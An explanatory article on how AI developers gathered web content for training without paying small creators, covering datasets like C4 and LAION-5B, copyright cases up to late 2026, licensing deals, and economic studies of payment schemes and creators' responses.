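# Unpaid web scraping for AI training and proposals for paying small creators

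## How public web content became AI training data

Generative AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and image generators such as Stable Diffusion, learn to write and draw by training on very large collections of existing text and pictures. Most of that material comes from the public web, including news stories, encyclopedia entries, blog posts, product photographs and artists' portfolios. AI developers took most of it without asking or paying the people who made it. Since 2023, some large publishers and platforms have sold developers licences to their content. Small creators (individual authors, artists and photographers, and publishers too small to negotiate a licence alone) have mostly received little or nothing. Companies, creators' organisations and governments have tried or proposed several ways of paying them.

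Even when a developer pays, the money may not reach the person who made the work. It goes first to whoever legally controls the work, often a publisher or picture agency.

### From a web page to a model

When a photographer posts a picture and a caption on her website, a crawler will eventually find them. A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages, saves a copy of each and follows the links to find more. Search engines have run crawlers since the 1990s, and most site owners welcome them because searches bring visitors. An owner who objects can post a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages crawlers may visit, but a crawler's operator can ignore it.

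Common Crawl, a small American non-profit founded in 2007, collects a few billion web pages roughly once a month and puts them online for anyone to download. Its founder, Gil Elbaz, wanted researchers and start-ups to have the sort of web archive that only search companies then had. It later became a ready supply of human writing for AI developers. *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) lists it with Wikipedia and the code-sharing site GitHub as part of the existing stock of good online data, much of which the leading developers have already mined.

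A raw crawl is full of menus, spam and repeated boilerplate. Google's engineers cleaned a single Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019 and called the result C4. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and removed repeated passages, non-English text and pages containing any word from a list of obscenities. They did not filter by ownership, and when the *Washington Post* examined C4 in 2023, its reporters found the copyright symbol more than 200 million times.

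The developer then trains a model on the cleaned text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token more likely. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. The finished model consists of these numbers, not the pages themselves, but it can sometimes reproduce a passage that appeared often enough in the training text, and courts disagree about what that means legally.

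Images are collected slightly differently. In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. Its volunteers searched Common Crawl's pages for images with written descriptions, usually the text that site owners add for blind visitors. They downloaded more than 50 billion candidates and removed poor matches using CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits an image. LAION published the web addresses and descriptions, but not the images, so a developer who wants to train on a photographer's picture has to download it again from the photographer's site. If the photographer takes the picture down, later downloads will fail, but models already trained on it will not change.

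Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B, a list of billions of images. A developer who wanted only pictures that anyone may freely use would have had far fewer to work with. PD12M, a dataset released by the company Spawning in 2024, holds 12.4 million images that are in the public domain or whose makers have waived their rights. LAION-5B is about 470 times as large. A developer also couldn't easily have picked out the permitted images within LAION-5B, because fewer than one entry in 1,000 includes any licence information, according to Cooper and colleagues. That would be under 6 million entries. The rest include pictures whose owners would have agreed to their use, but the list doesn't show which ones they are.

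No one knows precisely how much AI training data comes from small creators, because a web address rarely reveals who made the work behind it. The *Washington Post* found more than half a million personal blogs in C4, which supplied 3.8 percent of the text that its reporters could categorize. About a third of C4's 15 million sites could not be categorized, mostly because they had since disappeared from the web, and small sites presumably disappear more often than large ones. For images, the writer Andy Baio and the programmer Simon Willison examined 12 million from a part of LAION's data selected for visual appeal. Nearly half came from 100 web domains, with the image-sharing site Pinterest far ahead. But the top domains include WordPress, Flickr and DeviantArt, where individuals post their own work, and much of what people pin on Pinterest comes from other sites. The share from small creators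 is therefore probably well above what a count of domains would suggest, though neither study shows by how much.

### Training and retrieval

Chatbots also use web pages for retrieval, which has little to do with training. When a user asks a question, the system fetches pages for the model to draw on in its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. Matthew Sag, an American copyright scholar, gives the example of asking the chatbot Claude why a court had let Google keep its Chrome browser. The system runs a web search, fetches about a dozen news reports, feeds them to the model and returns a summary.

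Use of a work in training is harder to price than use in retrieval. In training, each work slightly adjusts numbers that trillions of other tokens also adjust, and no record survives of what any one work contributed to a given answer. In retrieval, the system fetches a specific page at a specific time, so someone can log, count and price each use. The harm is also easier to see, because a reader who gets a good summary may never visit the page. Payment schemes for training therefore tend towards lump sums and shared funds, while schemes for retrieval can charge by the visit or by the answer.

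Payments for training and payments for retrieval favour different people. A local news site publishes something every day that no model has been trained on, so it always has new material to sell for retrieval. If an illustrator's portfolio went online ten years ago, it is useful to developers mainly for training, and they may already have used it.

### Why the copying came free

In nearly every country, an author automatically owns the copyright in a text or picture from the moment of making it, without having to register or mark it. A photograph posted online is protected, and so are its caption, the blog post below it and the readers' comments, if they show a little originality. The web is full of protected works, and no register lists their owners. Many works appear anonymously or under a pseudonym, and others lost their credit as they were copied from site to site.

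A developer who wanted to pay would have had to find all these people, agree terms with each and send the money, and for most works the payment would not have covered the cost of doing so. Sag argues that training data is valuable in bulk but that the marginal contribution of any one item, even a whole book, is "approximately zero". If developers paid $1 billion for the images in LAION-5B and divided it equally, each image would earn about 17 cents, and a photographer with 100 images in the dataset would receive about $17. Sag reports that the American music collecting society ASCAP makes direct deposits only of $1 or more and sends cheques only for $100 or more, so by that standard $17 would be worth sending electronically. But someone would first have to establish which 100 images were hers, and an hour spent on that could use up the whole amount.

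Licences from large companies would not have supplied enough training text. Sag and a co-author calculated that the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. Sag concludes from this that licensing can never supply enough text for a leading language model, and he supports treating training as fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission.

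If no group of big publishers can supply enough text, developers depend on the mass of small contributors, whose work is worth a great deal in total but almost nothing individually. Such contributors do badly in individual negotiations, which is the usual reason for negotiating as a group or having the law fix a price. Sag objects that ASCAP can divide its income because it has data on what gets played, whereas nobody can reliably trace which works shaped a model's output. A society for AI training would therefore have to split its money equally among everyone who had ever posted anything, and he doubts that any of it would reach individual authors. His objection is strong against paying everyone on the web, but weaker against a scheme that covers a defined group, such as the contributors to one picture library. It would weaken further if methods of tracing influence improved.

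Secrecy also kept the price down, because owners can't charge for copies they don't know about. Cooper and colleagues point out that developers often keep their training data confidential, which makes it hard for owners to enforce their rights.

### Ways of giving permission and arranging payment

Under an opt-out rule, a developer may use a work unless its owner objects, while an opt-in rule requires the owner's agreement first. The choice matters most for owners who never hear of the rule, because developers may use their work only under an opt-out rule.

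A collective licence covers the works of many rightsholders. A collecting society sells it on their behalf and shares out the fees. The licence normally covers only rightsholders who have joined the society, but in some countries the law can extend it to those who haven't, usually with a right to withdraw. This is called an extended collective licence.

Under a compulsory (or statutory) licence, the law permits use of a work in return for a set payment, and the owner cannot refuse. A levy is a charge fixed by law that companies pay into a fund without licensing individual works. In the AI proposals, the levy is a share of revenue.

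### The law in late 2026

American judges decide fair use case by case, weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took and the effect on the work's market. A use counts as "transformative", which helps the copier, when it does something new with the work rather than merely replacing it. In June 2025, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's training of its Llama models on the books of thirteen authors was fair use. He found the use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, but PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) records that they gave him no evidence of such harm. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless read him as believing that training on protected works would usually be illegal, and quote his remark that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments". Another California judge had just reached the same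 result on training in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, though not on the company's downloading of pirated books. In June 2026 the thirteen authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, citing the divergent rulings on the question, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

By contrast, a federal appeals court ruled against an AI developer on 29 September 2026, in a case about a legal search engine. ROSS Intelligence wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Its contractor wrote some 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from judgments, and took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries that its editors write for each case. The trial judge found that the memos had plainly copied 2,243 headnotes. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS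 Intelligence Inc*, held for the court that this was not fair use, because ROSS meant to compete directly and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. She also noted that ROSS's system was not generative, since it returned existing passages rather than writing new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test how far her reasoning applies to generative AI.

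The two decisions conflict less than their outcomes suggest. ROSS was building a substitute for the product it copied, while the writers in *Kadrey* had not shown that Llama harmed their sales. If market harm decides these cases, small creators are badly placed, because a photographer can seldom prove that an image generator cost her a particular commission. The next large test is in Manhattan, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling the combined suits of the Authors Guild, the *New York Times* and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. The parties asked him in September to rule on fair use without a trial, and on 6 November he approved the filing of 56 briefs from outside groups, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

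The European Union has no general fair use rule, but Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive has a text-and-data-mining exception that lets anyone, including companies, copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightsholder has opted out. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026) describes why the opt-out works poorly. The opt-out has no standard format, so developers have trouble detecting objections even when they look for them. Robots.txt works only if crawlers obey it, and a photographer who uses it to block them may also disappear from search results. Courts in Germany, the Netherlands and Hungary have disagreed about what counts as a valid objection. Rightsholders also go unpaid either way, since a valid opt-out only excludes their work, and without one developers can use it for free. In March 2026 the European Parliament asked for the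 EU's intellectual property office to manage opt-outs, which could help with the lack of a standard format but not with the lack of payment.

The German photographer Robert Kneschke tested the rule by suing LAION, which had downloaded one of his pictures from a stock agency's website to check whether it matched its description. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024, and an appeal court upheld the result in December 2025. Hollich (2026), in *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, sums up the case as allowing non-profit research bodies to scrape works for AI datasets. Owners cannot opt out of the EU's separate exception for research, but commercial developers may train on what the researchers publish. The agency's terms prohibited automated downloading, but only in ordinary written language. The first court suggested that such wording would probably count as an opt-out, but the appeal court held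 that it was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION copied the picture.

Courts have also had to decide whether a finished model contains copies of the works it was trained on. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that any of the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy, because the model does not store the works. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on that point. A week after the London judgment, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music collecting society, holding that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by storing song lyrics in its model and by reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers. The evidence differed from that in the Getty case, since simple prompts had produced the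 lyrics almost word for word. That test works for a songwriter with famous lyrics but probably not for a photographer whose picture of a lighthouse is one of thousands in the dataset. Outside Europe, Hollich lists *ANI Media v. OpenAI*, in which an Indian court treated training as fair dealing, an exception similar to fair use but narrower.

*Like Company v Google* is the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals, says that Google used its articles to train the Gemini models and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, advised the judges to set aside the training questions as hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles, but he added that Article 4 generally allows training. He was less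 favourable to Google on retrieval. According to the Court of Justice's press summary, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), infringement of the publisher's reproduction right depends on whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall, and on whether the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. If they follow it, a small news site that leaves its pages open will have no claim against a chatbot that retells its reporting in different words.

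## Licensing deals between AI developers and large rightsholders

While these cases go through the courts, some developers have started paying for content. But they built their early models from free copies, which still limits what they need to buy. In *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, Stratton (2025) argues that developers put speed ahead of licensing because each wanted to reach the market before its rivals. Stratton, a former lawyer for the Association of American Publishers, cites a *New York Times* report that managers at Meta discussed, in internal meetings, buying the publisher Simon & Schuster and gathering copyrighted material from across the internet at the risk of lawsuits, because negotiating licences would take too long.

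Signing licences could also weaken a developer's fair use defence, because every licence sold for training is evidence of a market that unpaid copying could harm. Stratton suspects this is why developers labelled some of their contracts "access agreements". *Licensing of Text for Generative AI* (Smith, 2025) also notes that some developers claim to license only access to works. The tactic may have been unnecessary, since both California judges who ruled on training in June 2025 refused to count lost training fees as market harm. But it means that deal announcements often don't show what the developer has bought.

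### How many deals, and for how much

Rob Kelly, a former licensing executive, keeps a list of publicly announced or reported deals. It had 91 entries in June 2026, according to Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), and 99 by September, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Logue's *AI Licensing Deal Tracker* (2026) also listed more than 90 in June. Totals depend on what the compiler counts as a deal. One earlier tally included 79 agreements between March 2023 and February 2025, while Brown's *Platforms and Publishers* listed 100 by the end of the same period, covering 704 news brands. A former Meta dealmaker told Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one, which would mean thousands, but nobody outside the companies can check this estimate.

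News publishers account for 48 of the 91 deals in Kelly's June list, music and audio for 16, and images and video for 12. OpenAI is the buyer in 24 deals. The most frequent sellers are the picture agency Shutterstock, with seven deals, and Wikipedia's parent organisation, with six.

Most deal prices are not public. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) collected 73 public deals in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* and found no price for 57 of them. The other 16 totaled $677.3 million, using the low end wherever a source gave a range. An older estimate put the market at $300 million or more by September 2025. Academic publishers have done well. Quartz (2026) lists two Wiley deals worth $23 million and $21 million, and reports that Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, expected more than $75 million from AI in a single year.

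Developers' deals also now focus less on training and more on live access to content. In 2024 nearly all announced deals included training, but Kelly now finds that only about 40 to 50 percent emphasize it. Deals for retrieval and other live access rose from two in 2023 to 18 in 2025. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that Meta signed seven multi-year deals in December 2025, with CNN, Fox News and others, and has since added Condé Nast. An executive at the magazine group People Inc. described its own Meta contract as an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal". Under a flat fee, the publisher earns the same however often Meta uses an article, so there is no record of use for dividing the money among writers.

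### Who received the money: Reddit, News Corp and HarperCollins

Volunteers write nearly everything on Reddit, a large discussion site. Before going public in 2024, the company told investors that it had signed data-licensing contracts worth at least $203 million over two to three years, according to 404 Media's *Reddit*. Google's contract was reportedly worth $60 million a year. In a draft of its prospectus, Reddit called its content "a foundational part" of how many of the leading language models had been trained, so developers had evidently used the archive before they paid for it. But they also wanted new posts, and Reddit had begun charging for bulk access to its data in 2023.

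The volunteers who wrote Reddit's posts and comments received nothing from its licensing deals. Users keep the copyright in their posts but, by accepting the site's terms, give the company a free, permanent licence that it may pass on to others. Jia and colleagues note that Google, Adobe, Snap, X and Meta have been changing their terms on users' content, despite a warning from the US Federal Trade Commission that such practices may be deceptive. Even if Reddit had divided the full $203 million equally across its archive, which held more than a billion posts and 16 billion comments at the time of the deals, users would have received only about 1.2 cents per item, or about $12 for 1,000 comments.

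Data licensing still provides only a small share of Reddit's revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, the category that includes it brought in $48 million of the company's $895 million revenue, according to Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*. Investors had hoped for more, and the shares fell 21 percent on 31 July after the company announced no new data deals. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) adds that executives now want chatbots to credit Reddit and send readers to it, in addition to receiving fees from AI developers.

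News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal* and the London *Times*, signed a five-year deal with OpenAI in 2024, reportedly worth $250 million including credits for using OpenAI's technology. In March 2026 the *Journal* reported a three-year deal with Meta for up to $50 million a year. Together, the deals bring in up to $100 million a year, about 1.1 percent of the $9.03 billion annual revenue reported in AdNews' *News Corp posts record results as its pursues 'pilferers'* (2026). The deals matter more to profit than to revenue, because News Corp has already paid for the articles. Kelly argues that the OpenAI money alone could exceed the profits of most of the group's publications.

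All of this goes to the company, because American and British employers normally own the copyright in what their staff write at work. Published accounts of the two deals mention no share for reporters. Freelancers' rights depend on their contracts, and many newspapers' contracts give the paper all rights.

Book authors usually keep their copyright and grant a publisher only particular rights, and older contracts did not mention AI training. So when HarperCollins, which News Corp also owns, agreed in November 2024 to license some older non-fiction titles, it asked each author for permission. Press reports that Smith cites identified the buyer as Microsoft. The fee for a three-year license was $5,000 per title, and the author received half. The Authors Guild approved of HarperCollins asking authors first but thought the publisher's half was too large.

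An author who agreed to the deal between HarperCollins and Microsoft earned $2,500, or about $830 a year. That is modest for a book but far more than Reddit's 1.2 cents. Dividing the money cost little because Microsoft was buying a limited list of titles, and HarperCollins already had a contract with every author and a way to pay them. A self-published novelist has no such intermediary.

*The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025), a survey of deals from 2020 to 2025, concluded that most exclude the original creators from payment. Jia and colleagues found that only six of the 73 deals they examined mentioned a share for creators, and only one had a public payout, of $2,500, the same as HarperCollins's payment for one title. They describe documented royalties as "rounding to zero". The other five deals have no public figures, so the total that creators received is unknown, though probably small.

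### What a developer still needs to buy

A photographer whose pictures are already in a training set can't withhold them as a seller normally could, because the developer has copies and doesn't need her cooperation. The developer has a reason to pay her only if she can offer protection from a lawsuit, new material, or material that its crawlers can't reach.

The value of the legal protection a license gives an AI developer depends on how likely the rightsholder is to sue and how much they might win. If a developer sees a 1 percent chance of losing $10,000 to a photographer, it should pay her no more than about $100, plus what it would save on lawyers, to remove the risk. News Corp is a more credible threat because two of its subsidiaries sued the AI search company Perplexity in 2024. It also publishes new articles every day and keeps many of them behind paywalls. The photographer's new pictures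 may be worth something to a developer, but a crawler can take them if she displays them on an open website to attract clients.

Even if she could force the developer to retrain its model without her pictures, she would still have little bargaining power, because millions of similar pictures would remain.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer has 100 million works of similar quality, and each tenfold increase in the number of works adds $100 million to the model's value. The value of *n* works is $100 million × log₁₀(*n*), so all 100 million are worth $800 million. The table shows how little the developer would lose if some owners withdrew their works.

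| Works withdrawn | Loss to the developer | Loss per withdrawn work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.43 | $0.43 |
| 50 million | $30 million | $0.60 |
| 90 million | $100 million | $1.11 |
| 99 million | $200 million | $2.02 |
| All but one | $800 million | $8.00 |

If the developer paid for each work only the amount it would lose without that one work, it would pay about $43 million for material worth $800 million. Both figures are correct because they measure different things. Sag's point that a single item adds almost nothing refers to the first row, while creators who say the models could not exist without them are referring to the last.

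The middle rows show that even if half of the creators withdrew together, the developer would lose less than 4 percent of the value and would have no reason to offer them more than 60 cents a work. Collective bargaining would need nearly all creators to join, or a law that binds those who don't.

The example assumes that one work can replace another, but some have no close substitute, such as the only large website in a minority language or the work of an illustrator whose style users request by name. These rightsholders may be able to bargain alone if developers know they need their material.

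Vincent, a computer scientist who writes about bargaining over data, thinks many developers would also gain from firmer rules, because they sell text and images that rivals can copy. He imagines a laboratory that is about to lose $5 billion in contracts to a cheaper model trained on its outputs. If new rules stopped the copying but made the laboratory pay $2 billion for past scraping and $1 billion for the next year's data, it would still be $2 billion better off. The laboratory can't get this result by paying creators voluntarily, since its rivals could go on copying, so it needs a rule that applies to everyone.

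### Data marketplaces

Some companies broker deals between AI developers and rightsholders too small or specialised to find buyers themselves. Kaptur, a publication about the visual technology business, describes two. Protege, which was founded in 2024 and has raised $65 million, supplies licensed medical data, video, audio and motion capture. Troveo sells video and lets individual film-makers upload their own footage. By late 2025, Troveo had paid out more than $5 million and had over 2,400 licensors. That averages roughly $2,000 each, though large archives probably earned far more than individuals.

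Neither company's published figures include a standard price per item. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that AI companies were paying video creators between $1 and $4 a minute for unused footage, some of it through Troveo. Unposted footage is worth paying for because no crawler has already copied it. Troveo's head told Kelly that he had also sold an AI company something more unusual, a database of dog barks.

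A single still photograph is much harder to sell. Paul Melcher writes in Kaptur that the broker would have to register the photographer, manage a tiny contract and route a tiny payment, and that for ordinary pictures these steps cost more than the picture earns. He gives $0.003 as an example of such a payment. Neither broker has announced this as its policy, but what they sell is consistent with his analysis. Melcher adds that American photographers who agreed on a common minimum price could face prosecution for price fixing.

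### Are licences feasible?

Publishers' representatives say licensing is possible despite the number of works involved. Stratton points out that a licence from one publisher could cover more than 100,000 titles, while Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training, held about 190,000. The Association of American Publishers has only about 110 members. For news, he calculates that licences from 15 groups would cover 9.9 percent of the web addresses in OpenWebText, a public training dataset, and 12 percent of those in its successor.

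He also argues that developers can afford the fees. As a rough check, if OpenAI paid 15 news groups News Corp's price of $50 million a year each, it would owe $750 million a year, about a fifth of the $3.5 billion or more that Jia and colleagues report for its 2024 revenue. That would have been a heavy cost in 2024, but OpenAI's revenue has since grown well beyond that level, and most of the 15 would be paid less than News Corp.

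Stratton is persuasive about large publishers, but by his figures roughly nine-tenths of the addresses in those datasets would remain unlicensed after all 15 deals. He expressly leaves non-professional work aside, as does Smith, general counsel of a trade body for news publishers. But many small creators are professionals. A freelance illustrator lives from her work just as a publisher does, but a licence from her gives the developer a few hundred pictures instead of 100,000 books.

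The Scholarly Kitchen (2024) noted that the first academic licensing deals were not available to small and medium-sized publishers. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, says that News Corp's deal with OpenAI is an exception and that others mistake its price for a normal one. Kelly thinks medium-sized publishers are in the worst position, since large ones have lawyers and the smallest mostly want chatbots to help readers discover them.

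The best evidence against this pessimism comes from Factiva, a business news database owned by News Corp's Dow Jones. By late 2024 it had AI licensing agreements covering nearly 4,000 news sources, far more than any list of individual deals. Factiva already had contracts with publishers around the world and a system for paying them royalties. Like HarperCollins, it could add AI licensing to existing relationships, which is much cheaper than finding 4,000 new sources.

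### Would stronger rights be enough?

Developers may pay little because they can copy works for free. But even if a law required them to buy every work, creators would still earn too little to justify the best level of effort, according to a mathematical model in *Market Design for AI* (Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, 2026).

In the model, all creators try to answer the same question, whose best answer is *X*. Creator *i* produces *s*ᵢ = *X* + *ε*ᵢ, where *ε*ᵢ is an error. More effort makes the work more precise, meaning that the error is smaller, but each further improvement takes more effort than the last. A single AI company buys the works at a price *p* per unit of precision and combines them into one better answer. The correlation between the creators' errors, *ρ*, measures how much their works duplicate one another.

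When copying is free, *p* is zero and nobody creates anything. If the company must buy and bargaining costs nothing, the combined answer has exactly half the precision that would be best for society.

A simplified model shows how a company can end up paying half of what creators' work is worth and getting half the socially best precision. Suppose that precision *k* costs a creator *k*²/2 and that each unit of precision is worth *v* to the company. The socially best level is *k* = *v*, where one more unit would cost as much as it is worth. If the company offers a price *p* per unit, creators stop at *k* = *p*, and the company makes a profit of (*v* − *p*)*p* on each creator. Its profit is highest when *p* = *v*/2, which also sets precision at *v*/2.

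Duplication lowers *v*, which for *N* creators is proportional to 1/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*). For 100 creators, raising the correlation *ρ* from zero to 0.1 cuts both *v* and the price by about 91 percent. Farboodi and colleagues attribute this to leakage, in which anyone who sells a work also sells part of what similar works contain, and so undercuts the owners of those works.

Low prices for near-duplicates are not wasteful in themselves, since a tenth picture of the same lighthouse is less useful to society. In the simplified version of the model, the loss comes from a single buyer setting the price, so competition between developers would reduce the loss. In the full model, Farboodi and colleagues attribute the loss to both the buyer's power and the leakage.

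They also find what they call an originality penalty. When they let some creators follow convention more closely than others, the conventional ones work almost as hard as society would want, while the most original reduce their precision by nearly half. The company doesn't pay a lower rate for original work, but extra effort from original creators is worth more to society, so more is lost when the price is too low to encourage it.

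The model fits some creators better than others. It assumes that creators cannot sell directly to the public, an option the economists plan to add. It also assumes that they never work for free, although the billions of unpaid comments on Reddit show that many people do. The prediction that creators will produce less when nobody pays is more plausible for an illustrator who lives on commissions, although her income from clients would soften the effect.

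Farboodi and colleagues propose an intermediary that would bargain for creators collectively and pay them a bonus for originality, though they describe this part of their work as preliminary. The bonus would require an originality score for every work. Calculating these scores for millions of pictures could cost more than the pictures earn, since each is worth a fraction of a cent.

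## How photographers responded when Unsplash opened their pictures to AI training

Farboodi and colleagues' model predicts that creators will produce less when AI companies can copy their work for free. Economists could test this prediction on real photographers after the picture site Unsplash opened their work to AI training in 2020.

Unsplash holds about 6 million photographs and illustrations, which anyone may download and use for free, even in advertisements. In summer 2020, it released a dataset of 25,000 of these pictures for AI research and let companies use it commercially. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers who had pictures in the dataset with others who had none.

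Economists call this a natural experiment because it divided similar photographers into two groups, those whose pictures were included and those whose pictures weren't, without anyone designing it as an experiment. Anything that affected all photographers, such as the pandemic, should have changed both groups' uploads alike. If, for example, the included photographers had gone from ten uploads to five while the others went from ten to eight, only the difference of three uploads would count as an effect of the release. The two groups had behaved similarly beforehand, according to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary from the business school where one of the economists works. Selection wasn't completely random, though, because a photographer with fifty suitable pictures was more likely to have one chosen than a photographer with two.

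After the release, the included photographers uploaded about 40 percent fewer new pictures than the comparison group, and more of them left Unsplash. The reaction was stronger among professionals than amateurs, and stronger among photographers with more pictures in the dataset. New uploads also became less varied and more like what was already on the site, but these changes were much smaller. Esade reports that over three years the release reduced the variety of new images by around 4 percent and increased repetition by 2.5 percent.

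Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, puts the fall in uploads at about 20 percent. That figure appears to cover just the further drop after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion came out. The calculation in his appendix starts from 2.90, subtracts 1.01 for Unsplash's release, and then subtracts another 0.41, or 21 percent of the remainder, for the period after August 2022. If 2.90 is the level without Unsplash's release, uploads were down 35 percent before August 2022 and 49 percent afterwards. Two years at 35 percent and one at 49 percent average roughly 40 percent, which matches the original study.

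### Three other platforms

Three other studies of image platforms also report falls. Peukert finds it striking that the falls are similar in size, but the studies examined different events, and their estimates differ more than he suggests.

DeviantArt, one of the largest online art communities, launched an image generator called DreamUp on 11 November 2022 and included all its members' art in the training data by default. It reversed the default two days later, after protests. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, followed 4,947 DeviantArt members who did not use AI. Of these, 4,388 were digital artists, whose work a generator can easily imitate, and 559 made jewellery, dolls, woodwork and other crafts. After the launch, the digital artists published 21 percent fewer works than the craft artists. Since the average had been 1.43 works a month, that is about one work fewer every three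 months.

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent margin of error running from a fall of about 6 percent to about 34 percent. A second statistical method gives a fall of 12 percent, which could be due to chance. Some artists had also deleted their accounts before Lin collected the data. If most of them were digital artists protesting against DreamUp, the true fall was larger than estimated.

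Huang, Fu and Ghose (2023) studied two Chinese art sites. Early in 2023, Lofter introduced an image generator, while Graffiti Kingdom banned AI-generated pictures. According to Lin, artists on Lofter then published 40 to 50 percent fewer works, and the fall continued after the site removed the tool. Peukert reports that contributions rose on Graffiti Kingdom. Some of that rise may have come from artists leaving Lofter, in which case the two sites together lost fewer contributions than Lofter alone.

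Goldberg and Lam (2025) examined a stock-image marketplace that began to accept AI-generated pictures. The number of human-made images fell by about 20 percent, and weaker human sellers suffered most. Buyers benefited because the AI-generated images increased variety, quality and total sales. The study measures the effect of competition from AI-generated images, so it provides little evidence about how creators feel when a company trains on their work.

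### Consent, income or competition

None of these economists could observe why creators acted as they did, and Peukert and colleagues did not ask the photographers. But the timing and setting of each event rule out some explanations.

The photographers may have reacted because they expected to lose paid work elsewhere in future, which would fit the stronger reaction of professionals, or because they objected to AI training itself. They had agreed to let strangers reuse their pictures, but a photographer can be happy to see her picture on a poster and still not want it used to train AI. Competition from image generators can't explain their reaction in the first two years, because the public had no good generators before 2022. They also didn't lose sales on Unsplash, which was already giving their pictures away.

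When Unsplash later opened a paid service, Unsplash+, photographers whose pictures were in the dataset were three times as likely to join as the others. Unsplash+ offers both money and a promise to keep pictures out of AI training, so it is hard to tell which attracted them.

The evidence from DeviantArt suggests that artists posted less there because of concerns about consent. Lin also tracked 1,467 artists who posted on both DeviantArt and Instagram. Their output fell by 24 percent on DeviantArt but by only 6 percent on Instagram, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. If generators had made drawing pointless, artists should have cut back on both sites. Lin also found no sign that AI pictures were drawing viewers away from human artists, or that artists were keeping their best work off DeviantArt. But the margin of error on the Instagram figure runs from an 18 percent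 fall to an 8 percent rise, so a moderate decline there remains possible.

Lofter's artists apparently reacted to more than the use of their own work. The site said it had trained its generator on open data, not users' pictures, and withdrew the tool within days. Many artists either didn't believe the claim about the training data or disliked the site's support for AI.

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, a study of the anime and manga art site Pixiv, points to a larger role for competition. It reports that illustrators uploaded significantly less after a prominent image generator launched, while comic artists changed less. Comics were harder to replace with generated images because their characters must look the same from panel to panel. Both groups had much the same reason to resent AI training, so the difference suggests that competition mattered. Illustrators' posts also received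 fewer bookmarks, a sign that they were getting less attention.

Creators probably had several motives, and payment would address some better than others. An artist who objects to training may want the right to refuse more than a fee. One who expects to lose income might keep publishing if the fee were large enough. But an illustrator who has already lost commissions worth hundreds of dollars to a generator won't make up that loss from a share of training revenue if $17 is close to the right amount for 100 pictures.

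### Income and output elsewhere

Studies of freelance work provide more direct evidence about income. Peukert cites three, published between 2023 and 2025, which found that demand for translation, writing and graphic design had fallen on freelance platforms, along with employment and earnings. Demand for AI-related coding rose by 24 percent on one platform, but this does little to help translators who don't program. In real advertising campaigns, about half of the AI-generated stock photos tested drew more clicks than human-made ones, by up to 50 percent, and the other half drew fewer, by up to 25 percent. A client who can test several generated pictures cheaply and keep the best has less reason to hire a photographer.

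These losses would occur even if the developers had paid for every work in their training data. A translator whose publisher replaces her with a chatbot loses her fee whether or not the chatbot's maker licensed her old translations. Licence fees would make up for some of the loss only if they were large or raised the price of AI so much that clients went back to hiring people.

Activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions without pay, fell markedly after ChatGPT appeared. Peukert notes that fewer public questions also mean fewer human answers for future models to learn from. Paying people to answer would do little about this, because the people who left are largely those who used to ask questions and can now get help from a chatbot.

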